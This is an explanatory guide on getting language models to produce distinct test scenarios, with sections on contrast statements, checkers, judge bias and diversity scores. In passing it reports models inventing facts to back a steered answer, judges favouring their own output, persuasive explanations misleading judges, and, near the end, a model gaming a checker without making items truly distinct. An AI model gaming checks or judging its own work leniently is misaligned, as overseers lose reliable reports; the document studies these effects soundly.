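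The list also must not conflict with the rest of the request. If the team asks for two scenarios without proof of purchase but has already excluded "no proof of purchase", the model must break one instruction or the other. A more specific entry, such as "no proof, customer offers a bank statement, shop should check its records", still allows other scenarios without proof of purchase.

One disappointing reply isn't enough reason to stop. Suppose each new scenario still has a 10% chance of being useful, independently of the others. Three scenarios in a row will all be useless 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), so a team that stops at that point would often give up too early. With three batches of ten, the chance that every scenario is useless falls to about 4% ($0.9^{30}$). Real replies aren't independent, because a model may be stuck on one kind of case, so it's worth changing the category or starting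 a new conversation with the same list before stopping.

The count should include only scenarios that the team would add to its tests. A model can keep producing technically new cases almost indefinitely, with increasingly odd customers and ever smaller changes to the dates, so a search that stops only at an exact repeat may never end.

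## Making the model state how its items differ

To tell a useful new scenario from one that is only technically new, the team can ask the model to explain how its scenarios differ. A contrast statement names a specific property that one of two given items has and the other lacks, such as "The shop has already sent the refund in scenario 4 but not in scenario 7." A novelty justification explains why one item is new compared with all the others, such as "Scenario 4 is the only one in which the shop has already paid."

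With either requirement, writing the explanation might lead the model to produce more varied items, and the explanation gives a reader a claim to check. There seems to be no published experiment that compares the variety of items from the same request with and without one of these requirements. The first benefit is therefore unproven, and the evidence for both is indirect.

### Ten items make 45 pairs

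A list of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten scenarios need 45 contrast statements if each pair gets one. At 25 tokens each, the statements take 1,125 tokens, while the scenarios take 1,500 at 150 tokens each. A list of 100 scenarios has 4,950 pairs, and the contrasts would be about eight times as long as the scenarios.

Comparing each scenario only with the one before it doesn't ensure that all ten differ from one another, though it takes only nine statements. If A differs from B and B differs from C, A and C may still be the same. Suppose the model alternates between late requests and missing receipts until it has five of each. All nine statements are true, but the list contains only two kinds of scenario.

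Comparing each item with its nearest neighbour works better. Let $d(i,j)$ be the Hamming distance between items $i$ and $j$ on the relevant properties, and let $\delta$ be the minimum the team requires. Then

$$\min_{j \neq i} d(i,j) \geq \delta \quad \Longrightarrow \quad d(i,j) \geq \delta \ \text{ for every other } j.$$

If an item differs enough from the one most like it, it differs enough from all the others, so in a list of ten items, ten contrasts can cover all 45 pairs. This only works if the model compares each item with the one that is actually most similar. A model that chooses its own comparison can contrast James's kettle with a refund to a different card and never mention Maria's sweater, which is a closer match. Asking for "the scenario a tester would most easily confuse with this one" makes the easier comparison harder to justify.

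With a table of properties, nobody has to decide which pairs of scenarios to compare. The model fills in one row per scenario, with columns for facts such as the days since delivery, the proof of purchase, any earlier refund and the correct decision. Ten rows and four columns make 40 entries, from which a program can compare all 45 pairs. An eleventh scenario adds four entries, whereas contrasting every pair in writing would take ten more statements. The table can't show a difference that has no column, and its entries can be wrong.

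### Three scenarios and three contrasts

Suppose the shop refunds unused goods within 30 days of delivery, and the model writes these scenarios:

- **A.** Priya's toaster arrived 12 days ago. She hasn't used it, gives her order number and asks for her money back.
- **B.** Leon's backpack arrived 26 days ago. He hasn't used it, gives his order number and asks for his money back.
- **C.** Dana's blender arrived 12 days ago. She hasn't used it, gives her order number and asks for her money back. The shop's records show that it refunded the blender on Monday.

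The model then adds a contrast for each pair:

| Pair | Statement | Verdict on the statement | Are the scenarios distinct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | "B tests a request made after the deadline." | False, because 26 days is within the limit | No |
| A and C | "The shop has already refunded C's blender but not A's toaster." | Checkable and true | Yes |
| B and C | "C explores a different side of the refund experience." | Empty | Yes |

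A tester can refute the first statement by reading one number, which exposes a duplicate. The third can't be refuted because it makes no definite claim. Its scenarios do differ, though, so a bad statement doesn't prove that two scenarios are the same, only that the model hasn't shown how they differ.

A tester can spot an empty statement by checking whether it still fits when moved to another pair. "Explores a different side of the refund experience" would also fit A and B. The sentence about Dana's blender wouldn't, because neither A nor B mentions an earlier refund. The clause can rule out most empty statements by requiring the relevant fact from each scenario.

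### One justification against all the others

To justify the novelty of ten items, a model needs to write just ten statements, but each one implies a comparison with the other nine items. The word "only" makes that comparison explicit, because "the only scenario in which the shop has already paid" is false if the shop has already paid in any other scenario.

But requiring every item to have a property of its own is too strict. For example, four scenarios might pair a timely or late request with a receipt or no receipt. Any two of them differ, but each property appears in two scenarios, so no scenario has a property of its own. A model that must name one will have to invent it or choose something irrelevant, such as the product. The clause should accept a combination of properties, such as "the only late request without a receipt".

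### Before or after the item

A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation can affect only what comes after it. If $c$ is the request, $y_k$ is an item and $j_k$ is its justification, the two orders are

$$\text{before: } y_k \sim p(\cdot \mid c, y_{<k}, j_k), \qquad \text{after: } j_k \sim p(\cdot \mid c, y_{<k}, y_k),$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the earlier items. (The earlier justifications are also in context, but the formulas leave them out.) In the first case, the justification can steer the item. In the second, the item already exists and the model can only defend it, although the justification may still influence the next item.

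Research on reasoning suggests that this order matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a structured-reasoning prompt lost its benefit when the model had to give its conclusion first. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that when a model can see the answer, it writes a justification instead of working towards the answer.

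Putting the explanation first doesn't guarantee that it influences the items. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards wrong answers, it sometimes invented facts to support the new answer and sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow from its reasoning. A short answer is probably easier to settle in advance than a whole refund scenario, so early explanations may have more influence on scenarios. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, short outlines written in advance did shape the finished answers, but those outlines described what each answer would contain, and the model didn't have to explain how the answers differed.

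The order in which a model fills in fields can easily weaken a justification, as in the planning prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues used to divide creative tasks into five directions. For each direction, the model wrote a name, a description, an instruction for later calls, a sentence headed "why_broad" and finally a sentence headed "why_distinct", which had to explain how the direction differed from the others.

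The model writes "why_distinct" before any of the 150 items but after the direction it justifies, so the field could influence later directions but not its own. The first "why_distinct" has to compare its direction with four that the model hasn't written yet. A program checked only that the reply had five directions with the required fields. The later calls received each direction's name, description and instruction, but not its "why_distinct". Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test the prompt without the field, so the greater variety that their directions produced isn't evidence that the field helped.

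A team could give such a field more influence by putting it before the description, letting it refer only to earlier directions, and including it in the calls that write the items.

### Do explanations reflect what the model did?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The best recent evidence for faithfulness comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. They did for every model tested, raising prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But even for the models with the most informative explanations, they corrected only about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

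Other work is less encouraging. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, doubts that models' explanations reflect real introspection, partly because a model can produce a coherent but misleading account through flattery, bias or invention. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines how models explain their decisions about whether two records describe the same thing, a task close to writing contrasts. The explanations were fluent and easy to produce but only weakly faithful. The features a model named as important often didn't match the changes it said would reverse its decision. Better prompts didn't fully solve this, and some explanations were less faithful when the decision was wrong.

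Faithfulness matters less for a contrast statement, because the statement describes a scenario that the tester can read. "The shop has already refunded the blender" can be true even if the model had some other reason for writing that scenario, or no reason that anyone could state. Faithfulness matters more when the team wants the explanation to steer the items, because a sentence unconnected to how the model chooses is unlikely to change its choice.

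### Describing a difference and rating it

Some prompts ask for a score, such as "Rate the novelty of each item from 1 to 5," but asking the model to write how each item differs is probably more useful. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) compared models' judgments of research ideas with experts'. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, received each idea with descriptions of related work and had to explain what was new and give a score from 1 to 5.

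The explanations recovered 61% to 70% of the novel aspects that the experts had named, and 65% to 80% of the aspects already known. By the paper's measure, 0.6% to 3.2% of the novel aspects in the models' explanations were hallucinated. But the models' scores were poor. They missed the experts' rating by about one point on average and clustered at 3 and 4. The best model reached 17.1 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to all five scores. Most of the models never correctly identified an idea in the lowest or highest category. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, also found that models avoid calling an idea "not novel".

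Schopf and colleagues also trained a small classifier to read a score from a model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. The classifier beat the best alternative method by 22.3% on average, which suggests that the models had useful information that their stated scores didn't reflect. But the best result was only 25.2 out of 100, so that information was limited or hard to extract.

Models can be even more generous with machine-written work. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model gave every model-written story a perfect score for originality, but the human raters did not. Nothing in the texts identified the writer. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "generate a novel idea" in various areas of AI research. A computer science professor compared 30 of the results,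 each with an idea from a highly rated paper. The professor preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ideas novel.

Those 30 are not a typical sample, because Sternlicht and colleagues picked 25 of them for being cases where Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge in their pairwise tests, had failed to prefer the human idea. One expert read them, using a top AI conference's standard for "novel". The study's firmer result is that judgments of novelty change with the prompt. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel could change its verdict on more than half of identical pairs. When judges rated single ideas, removing a warning against trivial contributions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 12.7 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 8.2. A refund team that asks for novelty scores may therefore get scores that reflect the wording of its prompt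 rather than the novelty of the items.

Some evidence is more favorable to models. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), the originality ratings of two small models correlated with the reference scores at 0.60 and 0.67, and at 0.74 and 0.76 when the prompt included examples. So models can rank some kinds of work reasonably well. But even with a good ranking, the team wouldn't know whether scenario 6 repeats scenario 2. Also, in most of these studies, models rated separate stories or ideas, not the items of a list they had just written.

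Written assessments have their own faults. *NovBench* (2026) examined how GPT-4o and a specialised reviewing model describe the novelty of academic papers. Both usually found the main contribution, but they exaggerated it, added details that weren't in the paper and often missed other contributions. If a model makes the same errors when explaining how refund scenarios differ, its justifications will mix real differences with false ones.

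### Five criteria for a different solution

Some tasks need a more detailed definition of difference before anyone can judge an explanation. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*, wrote one with the help of several mathematicians. Their prompt gives a competition problem and one or more known solutions, then asks for a new solution distinct from them. Two solutions can count as different if

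1. they use fundamentally different methods, such as algebra and geometry;
2. their intermediate steps vary significantly;
3. they rely on different assumptions or conditions;
4. one applies to a broader class of problems than the other; or
5. one is significantly simpler or more complex than the other.

The list is much more informative than "different", but a model has to meet only one criterion, and some are easy. It could meet the fifth by adding ten needless lines to a known solution. In the refund task, the equivalent would be a routine approval with a longer story.

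Ye and colleagues gave this prompt to ten models on 605 combinations of problems and known solutions. The judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini was also one of the ten models tested, so it helped judge its own solutions. All three had to call a solution correct, and a majority had to call it different.

| Model | Correct | Correct and different | Share of correct solutions that were different |
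|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 66.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58.8% | 48.8% | 82.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.8% | 44.6% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.1% | 49.5% |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as Claude 3 Opus but repeated a known approach in half of its correct solutions, although both models were given the same criteria. The study didn't test the prompt without the criteria, so their effect is unknown. The judges used almost the same criteria, so weaknesses in them affected both the instruction and the score.

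One published example shows how a real difference between items can hide an error in one of them. The problem asks for the largest power of 2 that divides $13^4 - 11^4$. The answer is 32, because the difference is $13{,}920 = 32 \times 435$. The known solutions used factorisation, a theorem about exponents and direct calculation, while Gemini's solution used remainders. Gemini wrongly calculated the remainder of $11^2$ divided by 32 as 5 instead of 25. It concluded that the number is not divisible by 32, then gave 32 as the answer.

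All three judges, including Gemini, accepted the solution as correct and different. Yet they had rejected another model's answer to the same problem, which also reached 32 through faulty reasoning. The known solutions in Gemini's prompt all ended in 32, so it may have copied that answer even though its argument had ruled it out.

The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explained its verdict on each criterion. It cited modular arithmetic, the technique of working with remainders, under the first three, so it counted one real difference three times. On generality, it wrote that the solution offered no advantage but still gave credit for "a different perspective on approaching such problems", a phrase that would fit almost any pair of solutions. It did not mention the contradiction at the end of the solution.

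### How a plausible explanation sways a judge

Ye and colleagues manually removed the models' explanations of why their solutions were new before passing the solutions to the judges, so that the explanations wouldn't influence the verdicts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, show that this was a sensible precaution. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct, changing the accompanying explanation but not the answer.

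| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications did as much harm as deliberate persuasion. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers included a plausible explanation. They also rejected fewer right answers, so they had become more lenient but not clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

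Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Let $R_w$ and $R_r$ be the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and let $z$ convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_r), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(R_w) + z(R_r)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means that the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts answers more readily. Based on the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises $d'$ only from about 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge separately and found the same pattern, with an average change in $d'$ too small to distinguish from zero.

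Generic explanations that didn't support the answer made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. This suggests that empty contrasts are less dangerous than false ones that sound right. Not every judge was vulnerable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. The experiment also used images, while a judge of refund scenarios can check the disputed fact in the text. Still, it seems wise for any judge to compare the scenarios before reading the model's account of them. When Cai and colleagues had judges answer the question themselves before judging, rejection of wrong answers rose by 13% on average compared with persuasive explanations alone, though the effect varied by judge.

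### Ways to satisfy the requirement cheaply

The easiest contrast for the model to write is true but irrelevant, such as "A concerns a toaster and B a backpack." The model can satisfy a clause requiring "a specific difference between each pair" this way for all ten scenarios in the original refund reply. The team can prevent this by limiting contrasts to the shop's decision or the reason for it.

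That limit makes the model more likely to invent a difference. Scenarios A and B don't differ in a permitted way, so the model may claim that Leon missed the deadline. Requiring it to copy the relevant fact, here "26 days ago", won't prevent the false claim, but it puts the contradicting evidence on the same line. The model might also describe the duplicate accurately and keep it, just as some models noted that a document had too few items and padded the list anyway. The clause therefore has to specify what the model should do when no relevant difference exists.

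Third, the model may change the item to suit the explanation. If it has described the item in advance as "the only scenario involving a gift", it can write another routine approval and mention that the kettle was a gift for the customer's sister. The description is then accurate, but the test is no better. Sometimes the change makes the test worse. A request on day 31 checks whether the assistant applies a 30-day limit exactly. The model might move it to day 200 to make the contrast with a timely request more obvious, and the team would lose a borderline case.

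Asking a model for an explanation can change what it does. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to choose between gambles and to give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or full mathematical reasoning. Conversational models often changed their choices, and the longer explanation often made them less rational than the short one. More than half of the reasoning models stayed stable. The study tested only gambles, so it shows that the risk exists but not how often it would affect a list of scenarios.

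### What a weak statement is still good for

Despite these weaknesses, a statement of how two items differ saves work if it gives someone a specific fact to check. Without one, someone comparing scenarios A and B has to think of every way they might differ and decide whether any of those differences matters. Given "B tests a request made after the deadline", they only have to check whether the request is late and whether lateness changes the shop's decision.

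If the model's contrast is true and names a different decision or reason, the two scenarios are distinct under the team's definition. If it is false, empty or irrelevant, the pair needs another look, but the scenarios may still differ in a way the model didn't mention.

For the refund tests, the team could combine an early explanation with a table at the end:

"Before each scenario, write one line with the shop's decision and the fact that leads to it. From the second scenario on, also name the earlier scenario most like it and the fact that changes the decision or the reason. If there is no such fact, choose another scenario or leave the place empty. After the last scenario, fill in a table with one row per scenario and columns for days since delivery, proof of purchase, any earlier refund, the decision and the reason. Take every entry from the finished scenarios, and write 'not stated'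 where a fact is missing."

This wording is untested. The early lines give the model a chance to drop a duplicate before writing it, and the table can show where a scenario didn't follow its plan. For A and B, the table would show 12 and 26 days but the same decision for the same reason, so the team could delete one of them.

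## Deciding who checks that the items are distinct

A table of decisions and reasons exposes a duplicate only if someone compares the rows. The checker is the person, program or model that makes this comparison and decides which items are distinct. If the instruction doesn't name a checker, the generating model may do the job carelessly or not at all, and a tester who opens the file later has no rule to apply. The refund team has seven options:

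| Checker | What it sees | Cost for ten scenarios | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating model, same reply | The list and its own explanations | A few hundred extra tokens | Faults in items it has just justified |
| Same model, new conversation | Whatever the team pastes in | One call, about 2,000 tokens | Distinctions it also overlooked while writing |
| Different model | Whatever the team pastes in | One call, about 2,000 tokens | Errors that most models share |
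| Trained classifier | Two items at a time | Almost nothing per pair, after about 1,000 pairs of human labels | Differences that its training pairs didn't contain |
| Embedding threshold | A list of numbers for each item | Almost nothing | Small changes that reverse the shop's decision |
| Ordinary code | The fields of a table | A short script | False entries, and differences that have no field |
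| Person | The scenarios and what the shop needs | Perhaps ten minutes | Duplicates that are far apart in a long list |

Checking in the same reply takes little extra effort, but the model usually can't revise what it has already written. If it notices at scenario 9 that scenario 4 was the same case, scenario 4 stays in the reply. A model that reasons before replying can fix this in its draft, but it can still see its own explanations, and plausible explanations made judges more lenient in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. In a new conversation, the team can paste in only the scenarios, without the explanations.

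Code applies the same rule to every pair. For the refund tests, it can calculate from two dates whether a request is late, then look for rows with the same decision and reason.

An embedding threshold uses the full text but doesn't account for the shop's rules, so it will probably rate requests made on days 30 and 31 as more similar than requests about a sweater and a kettle. When Jain and colleagues compared automatic measures with people's labels, the correlation for embedding distance ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 depending on the kind of task. An embedding search can still find near-copies among thousands of items with little compute before a better checker looks at the rest.

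### Training a classifier on people's labels

*NOVELTYBENCH* needed a checker for about 220,000 outputs, too many for people to compare. Zhang and colleagues built one in four steps:

1. They labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs from a range of models, marking each pair as functionally equivalent or different.
2. They used 1,000 of these pairs to train DeBERTa, a small language model that sorts text into classes.
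3. They tested the result on the other 100 pairs.
4. They used it to group new outputs, comparing each one with a random member of every existing group.

The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs according to the paper's main text, but on 71.0% according to an appendix. A later study that retrained the classifier also cites 79%. With only 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the true accuracy could be in the low seventies even if the higher figure is correct.

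The alternatives did worse on the same kind of test. They included BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared sequences of words; BERTScore, which compares embeddings; and versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini trained on the same labels.

The classifier's agreement with people also varies by task, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.73 in the comparison by Jain and colleagues. It was trained on pairs from general requests, such as riddles and car recommendations, and not on the refund team's rules. Labelling 1,000 pairs to train a new classifier would take nearly 17 hours at one minute each. That isn't worthwhile for a team with ten scenarios, but it might be for a team that generates thousands every week.

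### A judge prompt, and labels from another model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used such a classifier to train models, rewarding answers that were both good and different from the others. The original classifier accepted only 512 tokens, too few for two long answers, so they trained another small model on the same human labels. This one accepted 8,192 tokens and reached 78%.

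They also asked language models directly whether the second of two answers would give the reader "substantially new or different information". The prompt tells the model to consider first whether both answers communicate the same key points, then whether the second adds significant ideas, examples or details, before answering yes or no. With this prompt, GPT-4o and o1-mini matched the human labels less often than the small trained classifier did. Both models are old now, and the prompt had no task-specific rules, so this result doesn't show how well a current model would do with the refund team's definition.

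The *NOVELTYBENCH* labels covered no maths, so Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for maths. They collected solutions from eight models and had Llama 3.3 70B decide whether each pair of solutions used different strategies. The classifier trained on these decisions reached 89% accuracy on 200 held-out pairs.

The 89% measures how often the classifier agrees with Llama, which produced the reference labels, so it isn't necessarily better than the 78%. Suppose Llama is right about 80% of pairs (an invented figure). A classifier that disagrees with it on 11% could be right about anywhere from 69% of pairs, if every disagreement adds a mistake, to 91%, if every disagreement corrects one. Llama's instructions were also generous, counting two solutions with the same general approach as different if they diverged in a crucial intermediate step.

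### Writing the rule down

Tan and colleagues trained nothing for *MemBubble*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the question, all ten answers and a written rule, and had it sort the answers into groups in one call. The rule starts from the same definition of functional equivalence and adds three practical consequences:

- Answers with the same core are equivalent even if they differ in wording, order, detail or caveats.
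- Two names for one thing are equivalent, such as a synonym, a translation, an abbreviation, or a brand name and the generic term.
- Answers are different if the user would act differently or learn something new.

The judge must put every answer in exactly one group and describe each group's shared answer in at most twelve words. These descriptions make the grouping easier to check, because a reader can see why the judge put two answers together.

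To test the judge, two people grouped the answers in 100 sets of ten without seeing its verdicts. Tan and colleagues compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two groupings keep pairs of answers together or apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The two people's groupings scored 0.843 against each other, and the judge's scored 0.762 and 0.791 against theirs.

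The index gives little weight to rare cases. In the list with seven routine approvals, two late requests and one refund to a different card, a judge that wrongly groups the different-card refund with the late requests still scores 0.91, although it finds only two kinds instead of three. A test suite depends on its rare cases, so the refund team should also check how many kinds the judge found.

The wording of the rule can change whether two answers count as distinct. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone wants the name of one shop for a leather wallet. Their trained model, sampled four times, recommends Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. They call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. Under *MemBubble*'s rule, the extra explanation doesn't count, so the two answers belong together. Someone who wants a list of shops would prefer to count them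 as one, but someone deciding whether to trust Bellroy might want both sets of reasons.

Neither rule would suit the refund team unchanged. A judge that took "refuse the refund" as the core answer would treat a late request and a request for a refund the shop has already paid as duplicates. The team's own definition also compares reasons, so it counts them as distinct.

### How often judges and people agree

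In the recent studies that report a percentage, model judges agree with people on roughly 80% to 90% of verdicts about variety. The lowest figure comes from *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), where people chose 100 pairs of maths solutions, half of them with the same reasoning and half with different reasoning. The judge was right about 78:

| People's label | Judge: different | Judge: same |
|---|---|---|
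| 50 different pairs | 41 | 9 |
| 50 pairs with the same reasoning | 13 | 37 |

So 26% of the duplicates passed as different. At that rate, a duplicate entry for Maria's sweater would stay on a refund list about one time in four.

Judging whole sets is also hard. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), GPT-4o and individual people agreed 80.6% of the time about which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. But agreement among the five people had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Human judgment is therefore an imperfect reference, especially when the question is vague.

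*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports closer agreement, 91.6% between people and 89.9% between the judge and people. These averages cover both quality and diversity, and people agreed much less about diversity. On the diversity measures, the judge agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with one another. The paper cautions against reading this as superhuman judgment, because it compared the judge with the combined human verdict, which smooths out individual quirks.

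Splitting the question of whether items are distinct into parts may help both people and models. "Is the decision the same?" and "Is the reason the same?" are easier to answer consistently than "Are these scenarios different?" The judge in *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares summaries of research ideas on separate points, such as the problem and the proposed approach, and also decides whether the core idea is the same. On most points, it agreed with the majority of three annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another. The test covered only 40 pairs and didn't compare this format with a single overall question.

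### Forty-five chances of a false match

A checker with a low error rate can still misjudge a list, because a list contains so many pairs. Suppose all ten scenarios are distinct and the checker wrongly calls two scenarios the same 4% of the time. The expected number of false matches is

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 0.04 = 45 \times 0.04 = 1.8.$$

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.96^{45} \approx 0.84$. A 4% error rate is optimistic; at the 18% rate in the maths test above, the expected number of errors is 8.1.

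What happens next depends on how the checker turns matches into groups. The obvious method is to follow chains: if A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group. One false match can then merge two whole groups. Imagine ten scenarios that really form two groups of five, such as late requests and refunds already paid. There are 25 pairs with one scenario from each group, and at a 4% error rate the chance that at least one of them produces a false match is

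$$1 - 0.96^{25} \approx 0.64.$$

So nearly two-thirds of the time, the checker would report one kind of scenario instead of two, even if it matched every real duplicate correctly.

A stricter method admits a scenario to a group only if it matches every member. This prevents one false match from merging two groups of five, but a missed match can split a real group and leave a duplicate on the list. *NOVELTYBENCH*'s method makes fewer comparisons, one per existing group for each new output, so large groups have fewer chances of a false match.

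Sorting everything in a single call, as *MemBubble* does, avoids combining 45 separate verdicts and uses fewer tokens. For ten scenarios of 150 tokens each and a 200-token rule, the input is 1,700 tokens, compared with 22,500 for 45 pairwise comparisons. With hundreds of items, a single call would be as unreliable as a tired reader, so the team would need to sort the items by category first.

With ten scenarios, it's safest to have the checker list suspected pairs for someone to read, without merging any itself. The 1.8 false matches then take a minute to review instead of removing two useful tests.

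### Does a model go easy on its own work?

Several studies have found that models rate their own answers too highly, which is an argument against using the generating model as the checker. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the effect. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard.

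Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different result. They had models judge selections instead of generated prose, so that a judge couldn't recognise its own style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had made it. The two studies are compatible if a judge responds to familiar writing as well as to labels. Refund scenarios are prose, so the medical study is the closer comparison, but leaving out the author's name has no downside.

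Some apparent favouritism is ordinary error. A judge that couldn't solve a hard problem may vote for its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for similarly wrong answers from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

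These studies concern how good an answer is, not whether it repeats another one. In the refund task, one model wrote all ten scenarios, so a bias toward its own style wouldn't favour one scenario over another. It could raise all ten quality ratings, though, and let weak scenarios through. When checking for duplicates, the greater danger seems to be that the writer and the checker make the same mistake. A model that treated a new product as a new scenario while writing may do so again while checking, even in a new conversation.

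A different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly to them, so if the team uses a second model, one from another company is a sensible choice. But a clear rule, such as "The product doesn't count", probably matters more, because it directly covers the sweater and the kettle whichever model reads it.

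### Distinct from the others, and worth having

A checker that looks only for differences will reward mistakes. The scenario in which a customer demands a refund for the Moon is distinct from the other nine, and so is one that breaks off mid-sentence. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measure what they call effective semantic diversity, which counts differences only among outputs that meet a quality standard.

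They tested it mainly on computer programs, where a machine can check both properties. Each of 108 tasks described the input to a function but left its purpose open, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs were equivalent if they gave identical outputs on all the inputs. Writing $V(g) = 1$ for a valid program $g$ and $S(g)$ for its outputs, the score for $K$ programs is

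$$\frac{\big|\{S(g) : V(g) = 1\}\big|}{K}.$$

If eight of ten programs are valid and they produce five different sets of outputs, the score is 0.5.

Running the code avoids relying on a model judge, but it can miss a difference when two programs agree on every test input and disagree on an untested one. Shypula and colleagues accept this because the error can only lower the diversity score. The method also doesn't show whether a difference is useful, since it counts a program that returns the sum and one that returns the sum plus one as distinct.

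Including quality reversed the comparison between models. When measured by embedding distance, the output of base models, which have had no later training to make them helpful, looked more varied than that of models trained on people's preferences. On effective diversity, the preference-trained models scored 1.29 standard deviations higher on programs because they produced many more valid ones. Their valid programs were still more repetitive than those from models trained only on example answers. The comparison also reversed for stories, though a model judged both their quality and their similarity. The models came from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 generations, so the ranking may not hold for current ones, but quality and distinctness both need checking either way.

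The way a score combines validity and distinctness can introduce a new fault. Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise score, in which a pair scores 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise. A valid program paired with a broken one therefore scores 1. Suppose a list contains five copies of the scenario about Maria's sweater and five unusable fragments. Of its 45 pairs, 25 combine a copy with a fragment, so the list scores 0.56 although it contains only one useful scenario. Dividing the number of distinct valid items by the length of the list gives 0.1.

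*NOVELTYBENCH* combines the two by imagining a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, continues with probability $p = 0.8$. If $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, the score for $k$ answers is

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i u_i,$$

where $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. Three distinct answers of quality 8 score 8. If the third repeats the first, the score is 5.9, and if the second does, it is 5.4, because more users get that far. By this measure, Llama 3.2 1B scores 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, although it gave more than twice as many distinct answers.

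Li and colleagues multiply the quality of each answer by the share of the other answers that differ from it. In the list with seven routine approvals, two late requests and one different card, that share is 3/9 for an approval, 8/9 for a late request and 9/9 for the different card. If every card has a quality of 8, the scores are about 2.7, 7.1 and 8. A nonsensical scenario with a quality of 0 scores 0 however unusual it is. In their experiments, putting quality and difference on the same scale and adding them worked nearly as well, so the exact formula matters less than including both.

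Quality checks can also be wrong. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a model agreed with people 80.9% of the time on whether 100 outputs were valid. GPT-5.4 and the study's judge, Qwen3.5-35B, agreed only 73.4% of the time.

The order of the checks matters when the checker deletes items. Suppose scenario 3 is a late request with no date, and scenario 8 is a good version of the same case. If the checker starts by removing duplicates and keeps the earliest of each, it will delete scenario 8, then reject scenario 3 as unusable, leaving the list with no late request. The checker should reject unusable scenarios before looking for duplicates, or keep the best scenario from each group of duplicates.

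### When the generating model knows the rule

A distinctness clause has to tell the generating model what counts as a difference. Stating that two scenarios need different decisions or reasons, for example, helps the model write better tests. But also describing how the checker will detect differences can let the model satisfy the checker without making the items distinct. Telling it that a program will compare the words in the "reason" column encourages it to write "late" in one row and "deadline missed" in another, even though both give the same reason.

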